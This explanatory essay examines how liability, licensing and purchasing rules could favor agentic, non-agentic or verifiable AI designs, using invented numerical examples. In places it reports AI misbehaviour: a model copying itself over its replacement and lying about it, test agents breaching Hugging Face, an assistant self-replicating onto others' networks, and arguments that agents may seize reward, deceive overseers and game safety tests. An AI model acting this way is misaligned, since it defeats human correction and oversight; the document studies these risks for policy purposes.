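# How regulation could favor some AI architectures over others

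## What does it mean for a law to favor an AI architecture?

AI regulation consists of the laws, court rules, licenses and purchasing conditions that governments apply to AI systems and the companies that make them. These rules seldom affect every kind of system equally. For example, a law requiring a person to approve every payment wouldn't affect a program that only gives financial advice, but it would remove most of the selling point of a program that pays bills by itself. A law favors a way of building AI when it leaves developers who build that way better off relative to other developers. Legislators sometimes intend this effect and sometimes don't notice it.

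An AI system's architecture is how its developers built and connected its parts: the model, its training, the tools it can use and the surrounding software. Engineers call that software a scaffold when it gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, describes a company that takes an openly available model, wraps it in a software loop and grants it write access to a customer database. The model hasn't changed, but the system can now alter records on its own, an ability the paper attributes to the combination of model, software and permissions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all of them relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which also power ordinary chatbots, so a rule written only about models can miss what separates an agent from a chatbot.

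### Agentic, non-agentic and verifiable designs

An agentic system pursues a goal through many steps and acts on the world with little human involvement. For example, the agent in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, can operate websites on the user's behalf. Staufer and colleagues used four criteria to decide which products to include. The system must make consequential decisions without continuous user input. It must break a high-level objective into smaller ones, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls on its own. It must have write access to a computer and choose its own tools. Finally, it must handle vague instructions across a range of tasks.

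Three tool calls is a somewhat arbitrary line, as any would be, because agency comes in degrees. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that agency depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and what actions are open to it (its "affordances"). Their example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't act on the world. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use two five-step scales, one for what a system can do, from reasoning over supplied text to writing in authoritative records, and one for how much it does without a person. They argue that a system working unsupervised should have less power to act, because nobody is there to correct it.

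A non-agentic system answers, predicts or explains but doesn't act in pursuit of its own goals. The web search inside ChatGPT, which fetches pages and returns a summary, is close enough to count as non-agentic, and Staufer and colleagues distinguish such features from browser agents for roughly that reason. The category also includes more ambitious designs such as Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues propose to train to explain the world without acting in it.

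A verifiable design lets someone prove, or mechanically check, a stated property of the system or its output. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells such a check for chatbots that answer questions about matters like employee benefits. Its documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, describes the process. The customer uploads a document containing its rules, and software translates them into formal logic. When the chatbot drafts an answer, a language model translates the exchange into the same logic, and the software checks whether the answer contradicts the rules. It reports the result to the customer's application, which determines what happens next.

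The guarantee covers only statements for which the customer's rules have a variable, so a student's claim to an extension based on a fake doctor's note can pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. AWS's launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertises the company's own figure of "up to 99% accuracy". The errors presumably come from the translation into logic, since a valid proof would not introduce them.

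Researchers use the same kind of design for mathematics. In *EconCSLib* (2026), a project for papers in economics and computation, a language model writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose compiler checks them. The code can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, but a person only has to read the theorem statement and confirm that it matches the claim in the paper.

Both of these products are hybrids, meaning they combine different kinds of components. In each, a language model writes and a separate program checks its output. Agent products can also be mixed. Of the 30 products in the Agent Index, 12 are chat applications with agentic tools, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, and the same application may answer one request directly and run a long task for another. Because products mix designs in this way, the three classes are better for sorting designs than products.

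### Four instruments and one choice

Governments have at least four instruments that bear on which of these designs a company builds.

Liability law makes a developer or operator pay for harm that its system causes. Under fault-based liability, also called negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays no matter how careful it was.

Licensing by autonomy requires permission before release and sets harder tests for systems that act with less human involvement. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), autonomous technology that is part of a regulated activity is already usually tested and certified before use.

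A compute threshold attaches legal duties to any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, set a registration threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the appendixes to physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*.

Government purchasing rules set conditions a product must meet before a public agency may buy it. They don't apply to private sales, but they influence design through the revenue a developer could earn from selling to the government.

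A simple model lets us compare all four. Suppose a developer picks the design with the highest V − K − L, where V is what buyers will pay, K is the cost of building the system and complying with the law, and L is the legal payments the developer expects to make. L weights each possible payment by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 million judgment counts as $10,000. Let A be an agentic design and N a non-agentic one. A rule favors N over A when it raises K + L more for A than for N. It changes what the developer builds only when that difference exceeds A's lead in V − K − L before the rule.

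An example with invented numbers, in millions of dollars, shows the difference between "favors" and "changes". Suppose A has V = 100, K = 40 and L = 5, which leaves 55, and N has V = 70, K = 30 and L = 2, which leaves 38. A leads by 17.

| Rule | Added to K + L for A | Added to K + L for N | A is worth | N is worth | Developer builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 55 | 38 | A |
| Equal burden | 15 | 15 | 40 | 23 | A |
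| Mild tilt | 12 | 2 | 43 | 36 | A |
| Strong tilt | 25 | 2 | 30 | 36 | N |
| Heavy burden on both | 60 | 40 | −5 | −2 | Neither |

The equal burden costs the developer a good deal but doesn't favor either architecture. The mild tilt favors N but changes only A's profit. The heavy burden also favors N, by 20, but nobody builds N. Purchasing rules act on V instead. If government contracts added 20 to what N can earn, N would be worth 58, more than A, without any new burden on agents.

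Real developers and legislators don't know these numbers very precisely. The limited evidence suggests that the lead for agentic designs is large in many markets. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from the summer of 2025 in which 62% of respondents, from 1,993 companies, said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents. Developers also rarely choose between two fixed designs. Safin and Balta point out that compliance requirements mandate more human involvement as an action's consequences grow, and a developer can often meet such a requirement by adding an approval step or removing write access. That is usually cheaper than starting again with a different architecture, so a strong tilt may produce a slightly more restricted A instead of the N its supporters hoped for.

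### Rules that name a design, a feature or a result

The fact that makes a legal duty apply is the duty's trigger, and it affects which designs bear the cost.

Some rules specify the exact design a developer must use. For instance, a health ministry might require that a proof checker verify the output of any software that sets drug doses. Such rules are hard for officials to write. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that regulators will almost surely never have the capacity to tell firms how to design, train and use their algorithms.

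Other rules target a feature that designs have to different degrees, such as autonomy or training compute. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes mandatory testing before release, tied to standardized levels of agency. It treats the level of agency as the developer's choice, so even a very capable system can run at low agency in a sensitive setting. Under such a rule, the developer can keep the design and reduce the feature.

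A rule can also specify only a result and leave the method to the developer. Executive Order 12866 requires US agencies, where feasible, to "specify performance objectives" instead of the manner of compliance. Liability for harm is a very broad rule of this kind. The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design* groups it with general duties to avoid accidents and pay a penalty when they happen.

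The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, treats design standards and performance standards as two ends of a spectrum, with most rules falling in between. Some other rules fall outside this spectrum and govern a firm's internal planning, such as a rule requiring a food processor to assess its safety risks and write a plan to reduce them. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) argues that this approach is better for general-purpose models. The paper is part of a wider debate over technology-neutral rules, which state a duty without naming a technical design.

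A law can affect architectures differently even if its wording is neutral. Staufer and colleagues note that a chatbot often does harm only when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can do the damage directly, for example by hacking a website. A law that makes developers pay for harm, whatever the system's design, would therefore probably add more to L for an agent than for a chatbot.

### Intended and accidental tilt

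A rule's tilt is intended when its writers mean to steer developers toward some designs and away from others. Aguirre's proposal, for example, would apply strict liability to highly general, capable and autonomous systems, while passive or provably safe ones could return to ordinary fault-based liability.

Rules written for another purpose can accidentally favor one architecture. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) discusses a higher standard of care for agents that a company builds or adapts for one domain than for general-purpose agents working in the same domain. The standard reflects the reasonable expectation that specialists know their field, but it raises L only for the specialized agent. The paper warns that companies such as OpenAI and Google might respond by not building specialized agents. Older laws can have a similar effect. ICLE, a law-and-economics research center, wants US agencies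 to find rules written around human workers and replace them with performance-based standards. A rule that requires a professional's signature on each decision barely affects an advisory tool but may rule out an agent that decides alone, even if the people who wrote the rule never thought about software.

A law's unintended effects don't always disfavor agents. *Mind The Gap* argues that the EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider that creates a model and the deployer that uses it, with no clear way to assign liability for an agent that someone has assembled from a model, a scaffold and permissions. Developers might respond to this uncertainty by treating L as high. They might instead expect that injured people will struggle to identify whom to sue, which would lower L for agents and favor them.

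Some researchers want an intended tilt because they think agents could escape human control. Bengio and colleagues argue that developers can't specify goals precisely, and that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, so a capable agent may learn to resist shutdown and deceive the people who could stop it. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) described a controlled experiment in which a model found in its files that a new version would replace it, copied itself over the replacement, and then told the human it didn't know what had happened. Bengio grants that nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, but he argues for precaution because the harm would be very severe. He and his colleagues also expect competition to keep pushing companies toward more agentic systems, so in the model, A's lead won't shrink by itself. Verifiable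 designs attract support because a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, while testing only samples a system's behavior. A proof may therefore give stronger assurance where someone can state the desired property exactly.

Opponents worry that favoring some architectures would prevent useful products, and they worry about who would choose. Staufer and colleagues credit agents with contributions to research in fields from chemistry to astronomy. They also report a McKinsey estimate that agents could automate $2.9 trillion of US economic value by 2030, though they caution that such estimates are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. Officials may also back the wrong design. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes Not Guardrails*, argue that fixed guardrails are poorly suited to a technology this varied and changeable. A rule written around today's proof checkers could well shut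 out a better method of assurance not yet invented. The Mercatus Center adds that design standards often discourage innovation and leave more room for government favoritism, but it concedes that a firm that builds what the rule describes can be confident it has complied.

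## How would liability for autonomous agents change what developers build?

Under liability, a court decides who pays after someone has been harmed. Developers who expect such judgments can work out for themselves which designs are worth building, so officials don't have to choose a design in advance. How well this works depends on how much of the harm developers expect to pay for.

### Care and the amount of risky activity

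Fault-based liability mainly affects how carefully a developer works. US courts often apply the Learned Hand formula, under which a defendant was careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies this formula to AI because it turns a vague duty into a comparison of costs.

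Suppose a travel-booking agent causes $50 of expected harm per thousand bookings, and a spending limit that costs $10 to run would reduce this to $30. Under a negligence rule, a developer who leaves out the limit has to pay for the harm, because the limit costs less than the $20 of harm it prevents. Under strict liability, the developer pays for all harm, so it adds the limit to reduce its total cost from $50 to $40. Both rules produce the same care, provided that courts get the numbers right.

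Under fault-based liability, a developer that has added the limit doesn't have to pay the remaining $30. It will therefore sell another thousand bookings for a profit of $20, even though they cost other people $30. Under strict liability, it would have to pay that $30, so it won't sell them. The legal economist Steven Shavell explained in 1980 that a negligence rule can make people careful, but strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity they undertake.

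Choosing to build an agent where a chatbot would have done is usually more a decision about how much risk to create than about how much care to take. A court hearing a negligence claim will typically examine how well the company built and tested its agent, and is less likely to ask whether it should have built an agent at all. But the choice of design can also be a question of care. The Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*, a proposal for US federal law, would have courts consider whether a different design could have prevented the harm while still meeting users' needs. Under that test, a plaintiff could argue that a less autonomous design was the reasonable precaution.

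### Fault, strict liability and an empty bank account

In another invented example, again in millions of dollars, an agent earns 100 after the costs of building it and causes expected harm of 30. A non-agentic system earns 80 and causes expected harm of 6. After subtracting the harm, society gains 70 from the agent and 74 from the non-agentic system, which is therefore slightly better.

Suppose an AI agent earns its developer 100 and causes 30 in harm, while a non-agent system earns 80 and causes 6. If developers are liable only when victims prove fault, and victims can do so for a third of the harm, the agent's developer pays 10 and keeps 90, while the non-agent's developer pays 2 and keeps 78. Under strict liability, developers pay for all the harm, so the non-agent becomes the more profitable system to build, leaving its developer with 74 compared with 70 for the agent's.

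Slightly better evidence rules wouldn't change the result. If victims can prove fault for a share s of the harm, the agent is more profitable whenever 100 − 30s > 80 − 6s, which is true for any s below five-sixths.

The share of harm for which victims can prove fault is also likely to be smaller for agents than for chatbots. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks a system called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. The system launches subordinate agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful and too general to show fault, and the developer can point to the tool's many legitimate uses. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that fault is hard to prove because neither the user nor the developer can foresee the particular steps an agent will take. With a chatbot, somebody has usually read the output and decided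 to act on it. If victims could prove fault for a third of the non-agent's harm but only a tenth of the agent's, the developer would keep 97 from the agent and 78 from the non-agent.

Even under strict liability, the victim has to find out whose system did the damage. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a homeowner who lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI reports that the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection, and some of the agents involved no longer exist. In the earlier example, if victims couldn't trace 14% of the agent's harm to anyone, its developer would keep 74.2 under strict liability, and the agent would again be the better choice for the developer.

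Arbel and colleagues propose that agents act through "algorithmic corporations", which would have identifiable human owners and a digital certificate attached to every action. This would make agents a bit more expensive to run but would make their developers and owners easier to sue.

Bankruptcy is harder to fix. Suppose the agent's expected harm of 30 comes from a 1% chance of causing 3,000 in harm, and its developer has only 1,000. The developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is 10 and it keeps 90. The non-agent's developer can pay for its small harms in full and keeps 74, so the agent is more profitable. Strict liability therefore has the least effect on rare and enormous harms, the kind that most worries Aguirre and Bengio.

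### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to insure against the full loss of 3,000. If insurers charged exactly the expected harm, the premium would be 30 for the agent and 6 for the non-agent, which would restore the non-agent's lead of 74 to 70. If the law required only 1,000 of cover, the agent's premium would be 10 and nothing would change. The requirement is useful only if the cover is about as large as the loss.

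The premium also has to depend on the design. An insurer that couldn't tell the two systems apart might charge 18 for each, leaving the agent with 82 and the non-agent with 62. The safer design would then subsidize the more dangerous one. Yao suggests using agents' activity logs to set premiums and offering discounts for particular safeguards. Htin expects insurers to notice patterns across many companies' accidents that no single company would see or admit to. Both ideas seem sensible for common accidents, and insurers have begun to sell AI cover. According to Yao, the Munich Re subsidiary HSB introduced a policy for small businesses in March 2026. But insurers have no claims to learn from for a disaster that has never happened. Some would refuse to cover it, and a developer that can't buy legally required insurance has in effect been denied a license.

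Joint and several liability is another way to make more money available to victims. It lets a victim collect the whole loss from any of the responsible companies, which then divide the cost among themselves. In the example, a large model company with 5,000 in assets might have supplied the model inside a small firm's agent. If both were liable, the victim could collect all 3,000. The model company would then have a strong reason to take over architecture decisions from its customers, perhaps by refusing to let its model make payments without approval.

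### Aguirre's regime and its safe harbors

Aguirre's strict liability for highly general, capable and autonomous systems would also be joint and several. The law would treat creating or operating such a system as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, as US law already treats handling explosives. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order a company to stop an activity that endangered the public, which matters because compensation comes only after the harm.

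A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system met any one of five conditions:

- It is weak, meaning roughly below the level of a human expert at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks.
- It is passive, with very little ability to act or carry out complex tasks without direct human control.
- Its developer trained and runs it with little computing power, at least ten times below the hard caps that Aguirre also proposes.
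- It comes with a guarantee of safety, security and controllability, through either a proof or an analysis showing negligible expected harm.

Credible estimates would be enough for the computing condition. For the other conditions, the developer would write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which an agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve. Aguirre also proposes tiers of regulation based on the same properties.

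These conditions would affect some designs more than others. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so it would stay under its existing regulation without the extra liability. Passivity would be hard to show for a general-purpose model, because the system must remain passive "even under modest modification". Adding a scaffold can be enough to break that condition, so a developer might need to train the model differently or prevent customers from connecting it to tools. Verifiable designs would qualify only if the guarantee covered the safety of the whole system. A proof that a chatbot's answers match an employer's leave policy wouldn't be enough, though the chatbot might qualify as narrow.

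The safe harbor can lead the developer to build the wrong system. If the agent in the running example earns 106 instead of 100, it is worth 76 to society, compared with 74 for the non-agent, and a developer who faces strict liability for both builds the agent. But if the safe harbor returns the non-agent to fault-based liability, the developer's expected payment for it falls from 6 to 2. The developer then keeps 78 from the non-agent and builds it, although the agent is worth more to society.

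| Rule | Agent keeps | Non-agent keeps | Developer builds | Better for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault proved for a third of harm | 90 | 78 | Agent | Non-agent |
| Strict liability for both | 70 | 74 | Non-agent | Non-agent |
| Strict liability, but the agent's developer has only 1,000 | 90 | 74 | Agent | Non-agent |
| Strict liability for both, agent earns 106 | 76 | 74 | Agent | Agent |
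| Strict liability with a safe harbor for the non-agent, agent earns 106 | 76 | 78 | Non-agent | Agent |

Strict liability for both designs already favors the non-agent, but only by the difference in harm, which a developer can remove by making its agent safer. The safe harbor also favors the passive design itself, by reducing its liability even when the harm is equal. If an agent caused the same harm as the non-agent, 6, its developer would still pay 6 unless it could meet the much higher standard of a guarantee, while the non-agent's developer would pay 2.

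With these numbers, society should want the agent whenever it earns more than 104. The developer builds it only above 108 under the safe harbor, but anywhere above 88 under fault-based liability for both. The safe harbor therefore blocks good agents that earn between 104 and 108, while ordinary negligence law lets through bad ones across the much wider range from 88 to 104. This result depends on the invented numbers, and the safe harbor would do more damage if courts could already make developers pay for most of the harm.

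The discount can also be a reasonable correction if courts miss part of the harm. When the agent earns 106, the non-agent is the better choice if the agent's true expected harm is above 32, even if its developer only pays for 30. Aguirre believes the systems he targets could threaten civilization, a harm no court could compensate, so he would presumably accept the loss of a few good agents. He expects companies facing this liability to hold off on such systems until they can make them trustworthy. But he concedes that liability isn't the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk, and sees it mainly as something legislators can do quickly while they set up a regulator.

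The Center for Humane Technology's framework would instead cover highly capable general-purpose models and any AI used for high-risk purposes such as hiring, credit or medical devices. It would cover a passive program that ranks job applicants, but probably not a simple agent that orders groceries. A developer would be liable only if the design or the warnings were unreasonably unsafe, and a court would presume reasonable care if the developer had followed the framework's rules on testing and disclosure. Despite the comparison to product liability, this standard is much closer to fault-based liability than to Aguirre's regime.

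### The case against strict liability

Htin argues that making developers pay for unforeseeable and very rare harms would act as a heavy tax on innovation and could strangle open-source development, because a developer that publishes its model can't control what others do with it. Without liability, though, the victims bear the cost of those harms. Htin's objection is stronger where agents benefit people who never pay for them. If the agent that earns 100 also produced discoveries worth 10 to outsiders, society would gain 80 from it, but under strict liability the developer would still build the non-agent. A government could make up the difference with a subsidy, but it would need to know roughly how much outsiders benefit.

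Critics also say that clear duties of care would make developers just as cautious as strict liability would, especially if the developer had to prove that it met them. This seems right for a known precaution such as a spending limit, but often nobody knows what the right precaution is. Htin accepts that engineers can't inspect a neural network line by line as they would ordinary software, and that courts may infer carelessness from the accident itself. Negligence law would then work much like strict liability, but with higher legal fees. A person who lost $50,000 because of an agent could rarely afford the experts needed to challenge its design, so a fault-based rule would in effect make developers immune to many small claims.

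The comparison with explosives is also open to objection, because US courts have mostly kept the "abnormally dangerous" category for activities whose dangers everyone recognizes, and experts disagree about the dangers of advanced AI. Legislation of the kind Aguirre wants would settle the legal question, but experts would still disagree about the dangers. Htin observes that courts have tended to impose strict liability on new technologies at first and to move toward negligence as people came to understand the risks. Htin treats this as support for negligence, but it's at least as good an argument for starting with strict liability, since few people would claim to understand the risks of autonomous agents yet.

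Strict liability might also discourage companies from disclosing incidents, because each disclosure would help somebody sue them. Mandatory reporting could reduce this problem, and Htin wants companies to report serious failures and near misses to a central database.

The economic argument for strict liability seems most convincing where nobody can say which precautions would have worked and the developer or its insurer can pay damages. Where a well-known precaution exists, a fault-based rule can get developers to take nearly as much care, but it doesn't affect how much of the activity they engage in.

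### Product liability in Europe and AB 316 in California

Current law is some way from Aguirre's proposal. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Companies update AI agents often, so the new rules may soon cover many existing agents.

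The Directive counts software as a product. Its recitals, which Lexaris reproduces, include software supplied as an online service and treat AI providers as manufacturers. A victim must show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people could rightly expect or that the law required, but doesn't need to show carelessness. Proving a defect raises some of the same questions as a negligence case, and a manufacturer would not be liable under the Directive for harm done by an agent that had no defect.

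Several provisions make a defect easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. In the worked example, these provisions would raise s, probably by more for opaque agents than for simpler systems.

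The Directive also requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. A company selling a checker that blocks dangerous outputs might therefore face a claim when the checker lets one through. This liability is a disadvantage for verifiable designs, though perhaps a fair one when the seller offers a guarantee.

Liability can also fall on the company that turns a model into an agent. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. The original risk assessment must not have foreseen the change, and the change must create or increase a hazard. The company in *Mind The Gap* that built an agent from an openly available model could well meet this test. A hobbyist who publishes free software outside any business is exempt.

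The Directive covers only some types of damage, which limits its effect on agents. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, as well as professional data. If an agent deletes a company's production database, the company has to rely on its contract or on other national law. A user whose agent wastes their money without damaging anything probably has to do the same.

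A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. For software under the manufacturer's continuing control, the relevant time includes the whole period of control. It is unclear how this defense applies to unpredictable agents. If a developer argues that nobody could have discovered a particular failure, the victim might answer that everybody knew the agent was unpredictable. National laws will also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defense, while Germany keeps it for most products.

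The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have covered fault-based claims. LexisNexis' *EU product liability for AI and software* (2025) discussed the effects of the withdrawal as early as March 2025. National negligence law therefore still governs many claims that fall outside the new Product Liability Directive.

California approved AB 316 in October 2025. According to Yao, it prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from using the system's autonomy as a standalone defense. It doesn't impose strict liability, and the victim still has to establish a claim. But the autonomy defense is mostly useful to companies with agents, so abolishing it removes an advantage that agentic designs might otherwise have had.

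### Judging the interface instead of the outcome

Yao's "Reasonable Agent Standard" tries to make fault easier to decide. Instead of asking whether an AI system's behavior was reasonable, a court would ask whether the developer had built certain safeguards into its architecture and interface. There are four:

1. Before any high-risk action, such as one that is irreversible or commits money, the agent describes what it plans to do and gets the user's confirmation.
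2. When it makes a recommendation, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
3. During long tasks it regularly checks that it is still pursuing what the user asked for.
4. The company keeps tamper-evident records of prompts, approvals and tool use. If records are missing, the court may hold this against the company that controlled them.

Yao describes a case from a *New York Times* report in which a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He had authorized the goal but not the payment. Under the standard, the developer could be liable if the agent had no spending cap and no confirmation step. If the man had knowingly given the agent broad authority to sign contracts, he might share the blame.

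The standard would mostly lead developers to add safeguards to agents rather than build chatbots instead. In the worked example, a third design could be the original agent with confirmation steps, which annoy some customers and reduce earnings from 100 to 94 but also cut expected harm from 30 to 15. Its value to society is 79, the highest of the three designs. If victims can prove fault for only a third of the harm, the developer keeps 89 with confirmation steps and 90 without them, so it leaves them out. If courts instead treat missing confirmation steps as fault and charge the developer for all of the unprotected agent's harm, the developer would keep only 70 from that agent. It would keep at least 89 from the protected agent, still well above the 78 from the non-agent.

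Yao would apply strict product liability when a system abandons its user's goal and substitutes another. Yao's example, based on lawsuits against Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm. Such a chatbot needn't have any tools or write access. Yao's classification therefore doesn't depend on architecture alone, and removing an agent's ability to act wouldn't guarantee lower liability costs.

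Mukherjee and Chang similarly propose using a system's safety architecture as a stand-in for the standard of care. Courts can check for a confirmation step much more easily than they can explain a neural network's behavior. But developers may then choose safeguards that courts can check, whether or not those safeguards work.

### When human approval only moves the blame

A confirmation step prevents harm only if the person looks at what they are approving. In a 2016 experiment Htin describes, a robot guided people during a simulated fire. The robot had malfunctioned earlier, yet every participant followed it toward a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe route. People also lose concentration when they watch a machine that nearly always works. Yao concedes that users may get used to confirmation steps and calls for experiments to see whether the standard's safeguards help.

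Suppose users approve everything, so the confirmation steps in the example prevent no harm. Expected harm stays at 30 while earnings fall to 94, so the system is worth 64 to society, less than the same agent without the steps. The developer may still install them, because if courts accept them as evidence of care, it keeps at least 84, compared with 70 if it leaves them out.

The blame then falls on whoever clicked. Htin calls this person a "liability sponge" and gives the example of the safety driver in a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The system failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the driver was watching a television show. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

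Sometimes nobody is held responsible. Htin discusses a hospital that buys a system to find tumors that doctors can't see. The doctor has no practical way to check the result, so a court might find that the doctor wasn't careless in not checking it. The developer can say that it sold an advisory tool and that a doctor made the decision. This is a serious problem for any rule that favors non-agentic designs, because a developer can make a system look advisory by placing a person between its output and the action. If that person approves hundreds of recommendations a day, the system works much like an agent, but its developer has a better legal defense.

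One remedy is to examine the quality of the approval. Htin would treat it as negligent to put a person in the approving role without designing the system around what people can realistically do. For example, a court's software could require a judge to enter reasons before seeing a computer's risk score. Operators would train on cases where the system fails. And if an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer was negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognized risk-management standard. These measures would make nominal approval less attractive as a legal strategy, although following the standard could easily become a paperwork exercise too.

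### The Hugging Face breach: an agent that nobody bought

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a US platform for AI development. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that two OpenAI models powered the agents and that OpenAI called the event an unprecedented security incident. Hugging Face hadn't bought the agents or agreed to any terms of use, and OpenAI hadn't sold them to anyone else.

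Product liability law fits such a case badly. The European Union's new Directive didn't yet apply in July, and Hugging Face couldn't have claimed under it anyway, because only individuals can. An individual who lost personal data in a similar breach might try. The Directive treats a firm that makes a product for its own use as a manufacturer, but the firm owes nothing under the Directive if it proves that it neither marketed the product nor put it into service. "Putting into service" includes the first commercial use in the EU of a product that the firm hasn't sold. A company could argue that testing isn't yet commercial use, and a test on servers outside the EU might not count as use in the EU.

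Ordinary negligence law applies whether or not anything was sold. A court could ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care to contain its agents, comparing the cost of stronger isolation with the probability and size of a breach. If California law applied, AB 316 would prevent the company from defending itself simply by saying that the agents had acted autonomously. The victim would still have to prove carelessness, and OpenAI would hold most of the evidence.

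Aguirre's regime would apply more directly to an unsold system, because it covers training and operation as well as the finished product. If the agents were general, capable and autonomous enough to qualify, Hugging Face would need to prove only that they had caused its losses. The Center for Humane Technology's framework is less clear. It includes developers who build AI for internal use, but its test is whether a design was unsafe "at the time of release", and a system still in testing may not have been released.

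Public enforcement is also possible. Soares reports that on 2 August the European Commission gained the power under the AI Act to investigate providers of general-purpose models and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A fine that large could influence a developer's decisions, but it wouldn't compensate the victim.

The gap affects which agents companies build and where they use them. If liability begins with a sale, a developer can run its most autonomous systems internally with little legal risk and sell a more restricted version to the public. It would have a reason to add confirmation steps to the product, but little reason to add them to its internal agents. Rules that apply to operating an agent, including negligence law and Aguirre's proposal, give the developer a reason to restrict or isolate those internal agents too.

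## How would licensing by autonomy work, and can autonomy be measured?

Under liability law, developers choose the design and may decide that a risky agent is worth the risk of lawsuits. A licensing regulator can forbid the agent, but it has to judge how autonomous and how dangerous a system is before the system has harmed anyone.

### A ban on long-term planning agents

Under the strictest proposal, governments would not let any developer build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and two colleagues argue for this in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024).

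The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, discussed the definition of a long-term planning agent in an interview with Cohen. Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and choose among them by how well it expects each to serve a given goal over a long period. An agent that tries to maximize a company's profit over ten years would fit the definition. A route planner also compares plans, but only for the length of a journey.

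Cohen and colleagues worry most about reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by giving it a numerical reward when it does well. The reward has to reach the system through some physical process, such as a person pressing a button or a program writing a number into memory. A capable enough agent could collect more reward by taking over that process than by doing its job. People would probably try to stop it, so the plan with the highest expected reward would also include keeping people from interfering. Cohen and colleagues think long-term planning agents in general have this incentive to deceive people and escape their control.

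Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that his version of this argument depends on several assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at working out what is happening in the world, and it must seek out information that is worth the effort. It must be unable to rule out that tampering with its own inputs would bring a high reward, and it must not lose much by trying. It must also have some way to take over successfully. The assumption about tampering is probably the easiest to dispute. Training might give a system habits that happened to earn reward without making reward its goal, and Cohen grants that many people would refuse a machine that gave them whatever experiences they chose. He finds the assumption more plausible for reinforcement learning agents, because an agent that is open-minded about where reward comes from should collect more of it.

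Regulators normally test a product before they license it. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's research center, CHAI, explains that it is hard to find out whether a system would try to bypass human control unless it is given the chance. An agent given a real chance may succeed, while a capable agent may notice that it is in a simulation and behave well until its release.

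A safety test might prove little if a dangerous agent can recognize it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent would try to escape control, and that a safe agent always passes the test. If a dangerous agent passes only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the estimated risk to about 2%. If it recognizes the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers the risk only to about 9.5%. The regulator won't know which case applies, because good results on earlier agents don't show whether the next one will recognize the test. Cohen warns that researchers could spend years and write hundreds of papers on a technique that works only until an agent figures it out.

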